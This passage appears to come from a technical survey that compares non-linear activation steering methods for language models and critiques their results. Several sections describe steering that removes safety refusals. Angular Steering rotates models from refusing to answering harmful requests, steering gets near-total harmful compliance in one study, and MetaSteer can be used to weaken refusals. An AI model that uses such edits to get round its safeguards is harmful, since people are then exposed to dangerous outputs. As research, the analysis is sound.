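| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

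The paper's claim that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering does not fit the lower half of the table. On free text, Curveball won three comparisons, lost four and tied one. On Llama, its average gain in tone was 28 points, compared with 49 for the single vector.

The linear results on Phi are suspiciously low for the multiple-choice questions. A single vector raised tone scores by 61 to 90 points but never moved a multiple-choice score by more than 2.9. The strengths tested may have been too small for the linear vector on those questions. Comparing each method's best result is fair only if the strengths tested cover the useful range for both.

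Part of Curveball's gain on Llama may come from pushing an activation harder when it has further to go. The developers measured the rank correlation between the length of each activation's push and its distance from its counterpart in the other class. The correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three behaviours on which Curveball clearly won. It was between 0 and 0.14 for the four tones and −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball lost. A linear method can also push harder on activations that have further to go if a probe sets its strength.

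This makes the missing baselines important. The comparison includes no method that varies the strength of a single vector, and no set of cluster vectors, although the developers found that different clusters of activations need different directions. It also lacks a degree-1 version with the same non-linear inverse. Even that version would shift different inputs differently, so without it the effect of the polynomial kernel can't be separated from that of the inverse. The results also don't cover fluency or general ability.

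### What the distortion ratio measures

The developers' main argument that activation space is curved rests on a distortion ratio. They train several autoencoders on the activations. The geodesic distance between two codes is the length, measured in activation space, of the shortest path that the decoders trace between them. The ratio is

R = geodesic distance / straight-line distance between the codes

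The developers computed R on 500 random pairs for each of four behaviours. Many values were well above 1, and the distributions differed between behaviours. They conclude that the linear hypothesis fails.

A flat space can give the same result. Suppose a decoder maps the code (s, t) to the activation (3s, t), which only stretches a plane. R is then 3 for two codes that differ only in s, 1 for two that differ only in t, and between 1 and 3 for two that differ in both. Multiplying every activation by 10 without changing the codes would also multiply every ratio by 10. Training pulls the codes towards a standard spread whatever the scale of the activations, so we have no reason to expect R = 1 even when the space is flat.

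The ratio can also fail to detect a real curve. If the code is the angle in radians on a circle of radius 1, the path along the circle is exactly as long as the difference between the codes, so R is 1 everywhere even though a straight push leaves the circle.

Dividing by the straight-line distance between the activations themselves would fix both problems. The ratio would be 1 for every pair on the stretched plane, and (π/2) / √2 ≈ 1.11 for the points (1,0) and (0,1) on the circle. Sparse data would still be a problem, because the method adds distance wherever the decoders disagree. A useful control would be to repeat the procedure on random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. This data is flat by construction, so only the excess over its ratios would count as curvature.

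Xu and colleagues handle this better in their prediction test, where they add rescaling and path-following separately. But they select the most curved pairs of personas using a ratio that also divides a rescaled distance by an ordinary one.

### A kernel method without an inverse

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid the inverse by moving the activation itself. Their method, KAS, gives each activation the score

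score(x) = (mean of k(x, b) over the positives b) − (mean of k(x, a) over the negatives a)

and steps in the direction in which the score rises fastest. With the linear kernel x · y, that direction is the difference in means v. With the degree-2 kernel, it is

2 (M₊ − M₋) x + 2c v

where M₊ and M₋ are the averages of b bᵀ and a aᵀ. The step is then an affine function of x.

This can work even when v is zero. In the previous section's example, one class has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −3 and 3. Both means are 0, so a single vector does nothing. The degree-2 direction is 2 (9 − 1) x = 16x, and adding 1/8 of it moves 1 to 3 and −1 to −3.

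In their experiments, Abdullaev and colleagues use a radial kernel and give every step the same length, so only the direction adapts to the input. They compared KAS with Curveball, CHaRS and a single vector on Gemma 2 9B, with a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in per cent:

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Single vector | Curveball | CHaRS | KAS |
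|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 58.5 |

No method noticeably changed survival instinct or sycophancy. Curveball beat the single vector by less than 2 points on two behaviours and lost by 12 and 18 points on the others. In a separate test on refusal, it had almost no effect at settings that kept the text fluent.

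These results come from the developers of a competing method, who point out that they had only 256 reference activations, while Curveball's developers used 1,500 to 2,000. The smaller set may explain some of the gap. Needing so many activations is also a practical drawback, since Braun found that 150 pairs were enough for a stable single vector in most datasets. KAS did well with the smaller sets, so non-linear steering does not always need more data.

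### Cost per token

Curveball compares each new activation with every training activation, then combines the training activations to map the result back. With n training activations of d numbers each, the work per token grows as n × d, while adding a vector takes only d operations.

For Llama 3.2 1B with 2,000 training activations, n × d is 4.1 million, so one set of comparisons and two weighted averages take about 12 million multiplications per token, compared with 2,048 for a single vector. Running the model takes over a billion, so steering at one layer adds about 1%, or about 10% with 20,000 training activations.

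The memory and time needed for fitting grow faster with the number of examples, n. The table of similarities grows as n², and the time to find its eigenvectors grows as n³. Ten times as many examples therefore need 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the computation, which is why the developers used only a sample of their data.

Approximating the kernel from a few landmark activations reduces the computation needed per token. Abdullaev and colleagues tried this for KAS with 64 landmarks. It raised the corrigibility result from 43.5% to 51.8% and lowered the immediate-reward result from 58.5% to 55.3%, but it made steering against refusal much weaker on all three models tested.

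## Classifier gradients, rotations and learned steering maps

Like kernels, a classifier's gradient, a rotation, a learned curve or a small adapter inside the model can make a push depend on the activation. In language models, these methods have steered about as well as a tuned fixed vector or a good prompt, and sometimes better, but the largest gains are in classifier scores rather than in text. The best evidence that a curved path helps comes from image generators.

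### Following a classifier's gradient

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, a method for steering towards several attributes at once, such as a tone that is both casual and cautious. K-Steering trains one classifier to recognise all K attributes from an activation and derives the steering push from it. The usual approach is to average the attributes' separate steering vectors, which gives each attribute only part of its push.

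The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It gives each attribute k a score g_k(h). To steer towards the attributes in a set T and away from those in a set A, one defines the loss

L(h) = −(mean of g_k(h) over T) + (mean of g_k(h) over A)

and moves the activation a step against its gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

h' = h − alpha ∇L(h)

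If the scores are linear, g_k(h) = w_k · h + b_k, then the gradient of g_k is w_k for every activation. The edit becomes

h' = h + alpha (mean of w_k over T − mean of w_k over A)

which adds a fixed vector. With one target, it points the same way as the smallest edit to a linear probe's score. Any benefit from adapting to the input must therefore come from the non-linearity.

The four-cluster example shows how this can help. The negative clusters at (0,0) and (4,0) need to move to (0,2) and (6,0). The score

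g(x) = max(x₂, x₁ − 3)

is 0 and 1 at the negative clusters and 2 and 3 at the positive ones, so it separates the classes. Its gradient is (0,1) at the first negative cluster and (1,0) at the second. With alpha = 2, each cluster moves exactly to its target, which no single vector can achieve.

The hidden units in K-Steering's network also compute a maximum, max(0, ·), so the gradient is constant within each region of activation space and changes abruptly at the borders. A single step therefore moves an activation by one of a finite set of vectors, much like choosing a vector by cluster. As with that approach, the step moves even activations that are already at the target, because the score has no upper limit.

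A single step of K-Steering still averages one direction per attribute, because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients, although each direction depends on the current activation. K-Steering can do more than average these directions only by taking several steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

The loss also averages over all the tokens in the text. The classifier scores each token separately, so the gradient at one token does not depend on the others, and the averaging only divides each gradient by the number of tokens. This contradicts Oozeer and colleagues' claim that averaging lets the edit take the whole sequence into account.

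### Fooling the classifier without changing the text

*Steering Language Models in Multiple Directions Simultaneously*, a blog post by Luke, a member of the same team, reports a test of an early version of K-Steering on six conversational tones. Luke edited 300 activations at layer 22 of Llama 3.2 3B and scored them with a second classifier, trained on separate data. When the target tones were casual and cautious, the second classifier's average probability for the two was 0.12 without steering, 0.33 with averaged CAA vectors and 0.99 with K-Steering. With concise added as a third target, the figures were 0.09, 0.19 and 0.79.

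The second classifier read the edited activations directly, so these results don't show that the text changed. A gradient step changes whatever raises the score fastest, whether or not later layers use it. Researchers use such steps to make adversarial images, which look unchanged to people but fool a classifier and often other classifiers trained on similar data. Two classifiers can therefore agree and both be wrong. Luke acknowledges that a classifier trained on the activations being steered may be unreliable.

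Oozeer and colleagues improved the test by steering an earlier layer and placing the held-out classifier at the final one, so that the layers in between can respond to the edit. But each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so part of the edit itself still reaches the classifier.

They used two sets of questions, one with six tones and one with ten debating styles, on up to three models. For each method, they searched for the largest steering strength at which a judge model still rated the text coherent. The other baseline, deep causal transcoding (DCT), finds steering vectors without labelled examples.

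The classifier columns show the average rise in the probability of the target attributes across five model-dataset pairs. The last two columns show a judge model's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how much more strongly the steered text showed the attributes than unsteered text did. The judge rated only the attribute combinations for which the classifier measured the largest difference between K-Steering and CAA.

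| Attributes at once | Classifier: CAA | Classifier: DCT | Classifier: K-Steering | Judge: CAA | Judge: K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Of the 15 comparisons given to the judge, K-Steering won all 15 by the classifier's scores but only 10 by the judge's. If the two methods were equally good, K-Steering would win at least 10 of 15 about 15% of the time. The judge's preference for K-Steering was also clearest with one attribute and almost disappeared with three, although the method is meant for combining attributes.

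The classifier figures fall partly because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so three target tones can average at most 0.33. With six tones, the unsteered average over all combinations is 0.17, which leaves room for a rise of 0.83 with one target but only 0.17 with three. The paper states that K-Steering beats CAA for every model and number of attributes, but its results show CAA ahead on Mistral 7B with two tones, at 0.12 against K-Steering's 0.09.

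When Oozeer and colleagues steered every layer at once, K-Steering and CAA each won two of six comparisons and tied the other two. Taking several small steps gave scores similar to those from one large step, so following the gradient as it changed direction brought no visible benefit. The classifier's non-linearity may still help, and repeating the procedure with a linear classifier would be a simple control to measure this directly.

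On 171 MMLU questions, K-Steering left the average score of both tested models exactly unchanged, while CAA lowered it by up to 4.5 points. A push strong enough to change the tone would normally change at least a few answers. The result could come from dividing the push by the number of tokens, which weakens it on long prompts like these, which included three worked examples.

The extra computation is small. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, one step takes about 2.2 million multiplications per token. This is hundreds of times as many as adding a vector takes, but only about 0.03% of the work of running a 7B model.

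### Rotating the activation

Adding a vector changes both the length and direction of an activation. Most current language models rescale activations to a standard length before the attention and feed-forward layers process them, so the output of those layers depends mainly on direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) therefore rotates the activation within a plane, which keeps its length the same.

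Let b₁ and b₂ be two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let p be the part of h that lies in their plane:

p = (b₁ · h) b₁ + (b₂ · h) b₂

To turn this part to a chosen angle theta, measured from b₁, one computes

h' = h − p + |p| (cos(theta) b₁ + sin(theta) b₂)

Suppose h = (3,4,12) and the plane contains the first two axes. The part of h in the plane is (3,4,0), with length 5. Rotating that part to 90° from the first axis changes the activation to (0,5,12), and rotating it to 180° changes the activation to (−5,0,12). The activation keeps its length of 13. An activation already at the chosen angle doesn't change, and one with a very small component in the plane barely changes.

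Vu and Nguyen show that addition and ablation (projecting out the steering direction) are also rotations if one restores the original length afterwards. Take h = (3,4) and a steering direction d = (1,0), which are 53° apart:

| Edit | Result | Rescaled to length 5 | Angle from d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3,4) | (3,4) | 53° |
| Add d | (4,4) | (3.5,3.5) | 45° |
| Subtract 6d | (−3,4) | (−3,4) | 127° |
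| Ablate d | (0,4) | (0,5) | 90° |

However large alpha is, adding the vector only brings the angle closer to 0°, and subtracting it only brings the angle closer to 180°. Ablation always gives 90°. Rotation can reach any angle, and its setting has the same bounded range in every layer. A good value of alpha, by contrast, depends on the length of the activations, which grows from layer to layer.

But the equivalence applies to the plane that contains h and d, which is different for every activation. Angular Steering uses one fixed plane, so it does not contain addition as a special case. The model also rescales only the copy of the residual stream that each part reads, not the stream itself. Adding a long vector to the stream therefore reduces the influence of later layers' outputs, which a rotation doesn't do.

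For refusal, Vu and Nguyen compute the difference in means between 416 harmful and 512 harmless prompts at two points in every layer. They take the difference most similar to all the others as b₁, and the first principal component of the differences, made orthogonal to b₁, as b₂. This takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. They acknowledge that their choice of b₂ is heuristic. When they steered in a random plane as a control, it had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

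Rotating every activation to the same angle discards information. In the plane, (5,0) and (−5,0) both move to (0,5), so later layers can no longer use the angle to distinguish prompts that suggested refusal from those that did not. An adaptive variant preserves more of this information by rotating only activations with b₁ · h > 0. This fixed-threshold gate works here because activations from harmful and harmless prompts mostly have opposite signs along b₁.

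### Coherence around the circle

In tests on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, turning the angle through a full circle took the models from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back. When rotation and addition were both tuned and worked in the plane of h and d, they had identical success rates on all six models according to one judge model, as the equivalence predicts. Ablation was much weaker. On Llama 3.1 8B it had no measurable effect, leaving 6% of the answers harmful, compared with 82% for rotation and addition.

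To measure coherence, Vu and Nguyen computed the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model. The table compares rotation in the fixed plane with rotation in the plane of h and d. Each cell gives the average over all angles, followed by the highest value:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane of h and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 5.6 / 56.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 / 2.7 | 4.8 / 33.5 |
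| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 / 17.2 | 3.7 / 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 / 15.7 | 15.3 / 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 / 2.3 | 8.3 / 35.1 |

The fixed plane avoided the worst breakdowns on every model. However, low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text, because repetition also lowers it. This may explain the average perplexity of 3.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison also includes angles nobody would use in practice. It shows that the fixed plane is safer, but not that rotation produces more coherent text than addition at a well-chosen strength.

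Without the gate, the two 3B models often produced incoherent text, including refusals in a different language from the prompt. The gate made perplexity lower and more stable. Scores on six short ability tests were mostly preserved across rotation angles, except on Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost accuracy from 160° to 280°.

Running Angular Steering takes little compute. Vu and Nguyen store the projection onto the plane as a full matrix, but a few vector operations give the same result, as they do for AlphaSteer's matrix.

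### Moving along a learned curve

A rotation follows a circle the researcher has chosen. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) instead learn the path from examples. Their method, KANSteer, works on image generators, where prompts can specify intermediate states directly. For hair, they use five prompts that describe it as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily.

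The method trains an encoder e, which turns an activation into a single number, its position on the curve, and a decoder γ, which turns a position back into a point in activation space. To steer, one moves a distance alpha along the curve and adds the resulting change to the activation:

x' = x + γ(e(x) + alpha) − γ(e(x))

Kernel PCA steering has the same form, with kernel coordinates in place of e and an approximate inverse in place of γ. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + z w, the edit is

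[c + (e(x) + alpha) w] − [c + e(x) w] = alpha w

The position cancels out, so every activation gets the same vector. With the curve γ(z) = (z, z²), a step of alpha = 1 instead adds (1, 1) at position 0 and (1, 5) at position 2.

For each concept, Butt and colleagues generate images from 800 random starting points, using all five prompts for each. Images that share a starting point have similar layouts and backgrounds, so the differences between their activations mostly reflect the concept. The encoder and decoder learn to reproduce those differences, with a penalty if the five positions are in the wrong order. Both are Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which build their output from learned functions of one variable, so each coordinate of the curve is a separate function of position.

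For every concept, the intermediate activations lay well away from the straight line between the endpoints. The table compares KANSteer with a fixed direction learned from the same examples, on two versions of the image generator FLUX.1. "Extrapolation" means fitting on the first three attributes and steering over all five.

| Measure | 1-step: fixed | 1-step: curve | FLUX.1-dev: fixed | FLUX.1-dev: curve | Extrapolation: fixed | Extrapolation: curve |
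|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change towards the target (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 | 0.053 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| Distance from normally prompted images (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 89.1 | 61.7 |
| Unexplained share of activation differences | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

With the fixed direction, images tended to keep the original attribute and then jump to the final one, while KANSteer produced wavy hair before curly hair. The intermediate states matter to the user here, whereas only the final output matters when steering turns Monday into Thursday.

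Even so, one number should describe a concept only roughly, since the curve leaves 47% of the activation differences unexplained in the best-known case, the 1-step version. The learned curves are also straighter than the results suggest. For hair, the most curved concept reported, a straight line captures 75% of the variation along the curve. Yet KANSteer's predicted average shifts for hair have a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the real ones, compared with only 0.20 for the fixed direction. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better direction or from the encoder. Keeping the encoder and forcing the decoder to be straight would separate these effects.

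Applying the method to language models would require examples of intermediate states. These are easy to write for formality or length, but it is less clear what five ordered degrees of honesty or corrigibility would look like.

### Steering as a flow

One can also describe the path by its direction at each point. Flow-based methods, such as TruthFlow and ODESteer, build on this idea. The activation follows a differential equation,

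dh/dt = f(h)

where the function f gives the velocity at h. If f is constant, the activation moves in a straight line and every input receives the same vector. K-Steering with many small steps is also a flow, with f(h) = −∇L(h).

A computer usually approximates the solution to the equation in n short steps, each adding f(h) times the step length. Each step is straight, so the number of steps matters when the path bends. For example, the velocity f(x) = (−x₂, x₁) moves the point (1,0) around the circle of radius 1 to (0,1) in time π/2. A single step of that length is just a straight push, and it ends at (1,1.57), which is 1.86 from the centre. Two steps end 1.62 from the centre, and ten steps end 1.13 from it.

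Flow matching is a common way to learn f from examples. It pairs a negative activation a with a positive activation b, picks a random point a + t (b − a) between them, and trains a network to predict b − a from that point and the time t. If every pair has the same difference, the network learns a constant, and the method reduces to single-vector steering. Otherwise, the network learns the average shift of the pairs whose paths pass through each point. In the four-cluster example, with the right pairs, this average is (0,2) on the left and (2,0) on the right.

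A learned steering map is more flexible than a stored vector per cluster, but a few hundred contrast pairs are little data for fitting one in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units has about 2.1 million weights. Running it ten times per token would add about 0.3% to the computation of a 7B model, so the shortage of data is a bigger obstacle than the added computation.

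### Training an adapter to steer

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, change the model's attention weights instead of its activations. Each attention layer multiplies activations by four matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and final output. MetaSteer adds a small learned correction to each matrix W:

W' = W + A Bᵀ

The correction is a LoRA adapter, a standard fine-tuning tool, in which A and B have only 16 columns each. For an activation z, written as a row, it adds z A Bᵀ, which is linear in z and stays within 16 dimensions. The overall effect is non-linear because attention compares queries with keys and uses the results to weight the values, so the same adapter can push activations differently in different contexts.

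The concept itself is written in the prompt. Each prompt contains an instruction, followed by a field labelled "Steering Direction" that describes the concept in words. Jafari and colleagues train the adapter with direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares an answer y₊ that shows the concept with an answer y₋ that does not:

loss = −log σ(beta [r(y₊) − r(y₋)])

σ is the logistic function, beta is a constant, and r(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the adapted model to its probability under the original one. Training lowers the loss by making y₊ relatively more likely.

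One adapter per model then works for concepts it was not trained on. AxBench combines concept, instruction and fluency scores on a scale from 0 to 2. On this benchmark, MetaSteer raised the best prompting method's score from 1.32 to 1.55 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.05 to 1.51 on Gemma 2 2B and from 1.53 to 1.59 on Qwen3 4B. On Gemma 2 2B, the instruction score fell from 1.77 to 1.47, so the model expressed the concept more strongly but followed the request less well.

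AxBench is an easy test of transfer because the training data come from the same collection. A separate test of answering in a requested language is more convincing. On that test, MetaSteer beat the best reference method on all six models, by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On personality traits, the two were practically equal.

Jafari and colleagues also steered models towards emotions while the models played games about dividing money, and checked whether their behaviour shifted in the same direction as people's does. MetaSteer averaged 17.8 out of 30 across the six models, compared with 15.2 for the reference method. Random shifts would score about 15, so neither method reproduced human behaviour well.

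MetaSteer amounts to fine-tuning a model to obey a particular field in its prompt, because the prompt names the concept. This creates a safety problem. Jafari and colleagues tested it by splitting harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a harmful steering direction, and found that MetaSteer can weaken refusals in some contexts.

### What remains of steering's simplicity

The table compares what each method has to learn. The counts assume activations of 4,096 numbers, except for KANSteer, where they have 3,072, and MetaSteer's count is for Llama 3.1 8B:

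| Method | Examples used for fitting | Numbers to fit | Training through the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, as tested against K-Steering | 100 pairs per attribute | 4,096 per attribute | No |
| K-Steering | About 1,000 questions, answered in six tones or ten styles | 1.1 million | No |
| Angular Steering | 928 prompts | 8,192 | No |
| KANSteer | 4,000 images per concept | About 31,000 for the curve, plus the encoder | No |
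| MetaSteer | 61,857 or 164,845 preference pairs | 13.6 million | Yes |

The last column shows the largest practical difference. Fitting the first four methods requires only recorded activations, not gradients through the language model. MetaSteer needs those gradients for every training example, but its training still fits on a single GPU. The adapter can then be merged into the weights so that it doesn't slow the model down.

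Steering and fine-tuning can make the same form of edit. The smallest possible adapter, with one column in A and one in B, adds (a · h) b to the activation for some vectors a and b. AlphaSteer's edit has the same form, but AlphaSteer calculates its vectors directly from recorded activations, whereas an adapter learns them from the model's answers. Fitting an adapter therefore takes more compute, but the training rewards changes in the model's text, not just in a classifier's score.

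K-Steering and Angular Steering keep most of the convenience of a steering vector. A user can change the strength or angle at any time, or switch the edit off for a single request. MetaSteer is trained and tested at one fixed strength, so it offers less of this flexibility, but it handles a new concept without new examples. Training it makes most sense for someone who needs many concepts. For a single behaviour, the obvious alternative is a small adapter fine-tuned on the same contrast set, but none of the four studies compares its method with one.

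## Side effects and comparisons between methods

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. Two methods from 2026 try to limit these side effects by changing the steering edit itself, and one of them kept most of a model's abilities without a gate or clusters. But in a comparison of 23 methods, any steering method that had a stronger effect than a generated prompt also caused more side effects.

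### How far side effects spread

Most studies check for side effects with a few ability tests. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 of these behaviours, one at a time, with difference-in-means vectors. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

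Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. Differences in how elaborate the answers were accounted for about 64% of the variation. Some vectors made answers more elaborate, which raised initiative and depth of explanation and lowered concision, and others did the reverse.

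Side effects between two traits are often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict side effects that depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal either, so a steering vector at right angles to that direction isn't necessarily safe. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how the later layers transform the vector. For the larger side effects, this method predicted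 whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, without running the steered model.

### Activations that no prompt produces

A common explanation for the damage is that steering puts a model into states it never reaches on its own. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Let h' be the steered activation for one prompt and g the ordinary activation for a different prompt, at any token positions. If the steering vector is a difference in means with at least two examples per class, then

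P(h' = g) = 0

The probability is over the model's random initial weights. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, a continuous distribution for these weights, finitely many training steps, and model functions that are real-analytic (equal to their Taylor series around every point).

The proof treats the squared distance between h' and g as an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so one choice of weights for which the two activations differ is enough to prove that they almost surely differ. A related theorem shows that when vectors are chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

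The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one. If prompts could produce only the values 0, 1 and 2, a push of 0.3 would move an activation out of that set, but so would a push of 0.0000003, which would hardly affect the text. So leaving the set can't by itself explain the damage. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to later work.

One study tested three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using a search that recovers a prompt from its activations. The search found no match for steered activations, even for the first token. The nearest natural activations mostly belonged to the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

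The theorem also does not rule out a prompt that produces the same behaviour as steering, although the paper claims it does, because different activations can lead to the same text. With 32 or 64 examples of compliance in the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B often answered harmful requests, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, forcing the answer to begin with "Here" raised the measured rate of compliance from 40% to 98%, compared with 100% for steering.

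The paper is still right to warn that success with steering doesn't show that someone who can only write prompts could do the same. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbed activations complied with 0% of harmful requests when its answer began with "Here", but with 91% under steering.

### Weighting the disturbance

Even a small edit can do damage if it changes something the model relies on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to choose the least harmful edit for a given amount of steering. Their method, COAST, scales the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1. It then looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine similarity with d and minimises

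(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of a aᵀ over activations a from a sample of text. The formula penalizes changes more heavily in directions where activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions most.

For example, suppose d = (1,0,0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and x must have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with d. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If Σ is diagonal with entries 1, 9 and 1, a squared change in the second coordinate counts nine times as much as one in the third. COAST then gives about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which nearly preserves the second coordinate and lowers the weighted squared change from 0.52 to 0.42. In practice, COAST starts from the plain rotation and takes gradient steps that keep the length and the cosine fixed.

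Nguyen and colleagues steered four models against refusal. COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy on ability tests than adding a vector did at the same success rate, and it had up to 30% more success than Angular Steering. But it barely beat plain rotation in the plane of h and d. Each cell gives the success rate, then the accuracy, averaged over steering angles from 0° to 180°:

| Model | Plain rotation | COAST |
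|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 / 60.1 | 54.8 / 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 / 66.0 | 52.1 / 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 / 71.9 | 19.5 / 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6 / 71.4 | 6.9 / 71.4 |

Most of COAST's advantage over adding a vector must therefore come from preserving the activation's length and stopping at a set angle, which plain rotation also does, with little coming from the weighting by Σ.

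COAST's weighting may also be wrong. An edit that stays close to natural activations would avoid directions in which activations hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance penalises changes in those directions because it uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. COAST does roughly the opposite and avoids directions in which activations are large. The two explanations of damage therefore imply different edits, and COAST's near tie with plain rotation, which treats all directions alike, isn't evidence for either.

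Nguyen and colleagues support their measure of disturbance by reporting that, on Qwen 2.5 14B, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. But they varied the steering strength, and stronger steering both increases the disturbance and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the edit's size would show a similar correlation. Comparing edits of equal length in different directions would be more informative.

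### Protecting attention

Luo and colleagues identify a more specific cause of damage. In an attention head, the current token has a query q, and each token j in its context has a key k_j. The score q · k_j, divided by a constant, determines how much attention token j gets. Some methods add a steering vector r to the query, which changes each token's score by an amount proportional to r · k_j. Changing every score equally would leave attention the same, so these methods affect attention only through differences between keys.

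In a context of about 250 tokens, an attention head typically gives 80% of its attention to fewer than 30 tokens. Luo and colleagues call these focus tokens, and found that steering often moves attention from them to the rest. In one maths problem, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt.

Their method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), removes the part of r that causes this shift:

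1. Run the model on ordinary tasks and take the differences between the keys of focus tokens, k_a, and the keys of other tokens, k_b.
2. Compute the average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ.
3. Project out of r the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of this matrix.
4. Do this only in the fifth of the heads where r would disturb attention most.

Suppose the focus tokens have keys (2,1) and (2,−1), one other token has key (0,0), and the query is (1,0). Ignoring the constant, the scores are 2, 2 and 0, and the third token gets 6% of the attention. Adding r = (−1,1) to the query changes the scores to 1, −1 and 0, which raises the third token's share to 24%. Removing the leading eigenvector, (1,0), from r leaves (0,1). Adding this to the original query instead gives scores of 3, 1 and 0, so the third token gets only 4%, and steering still shifts attention from the second focus token to the first.

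Luo and colleagues also tried to prevent all changes in attention. Removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variance in the keys almost eliminated the steering effect. Steering therefore depends on some changes in attention, and SKOP is designed to block only the harmful ones.

The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B. The second column gives the average of a judge's scores, from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. The last column gives average accuracy on tests of instruction following, science, common sense and maths. SADI builds a steering vector for each input.

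| Method | Three behaviours | TruthfulQA | Four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| CAA | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| CAST | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| Angular Steering | 2.12 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and reduced the loss of ability from 33 points to 4. It still adds the same vector to every input, so in this test a better vector preserved more of the model's abilities than CAST's gate did.

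SKOP preserved ability better than ordinary query steering at every strength that Luo and colleagues tried.

SKOP also helped with long prompts. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched a 16,000-token text for a planted fact. Without steering, the model found the fact 98% of the time. With ordinary query steering, it found the fact 73% of the time and used quotation marks 36% of the time. SKOP raised these figures to 88% and 72%. The method applies only to steering vectors added to queries. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys and values at once, so its effect on attention is harder to isolate.

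### Comparing kinds of edit

Controlled comparisons help explain when a more flexible edit is worth its drawbacks. *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) compares fixed vectors with more flexible edits that include projections, all trained for a small artificial classification task. The experiments made the task harder by packing more features into each dimension of the activations, steering more attributes at once, and giving each attribute more possible values.

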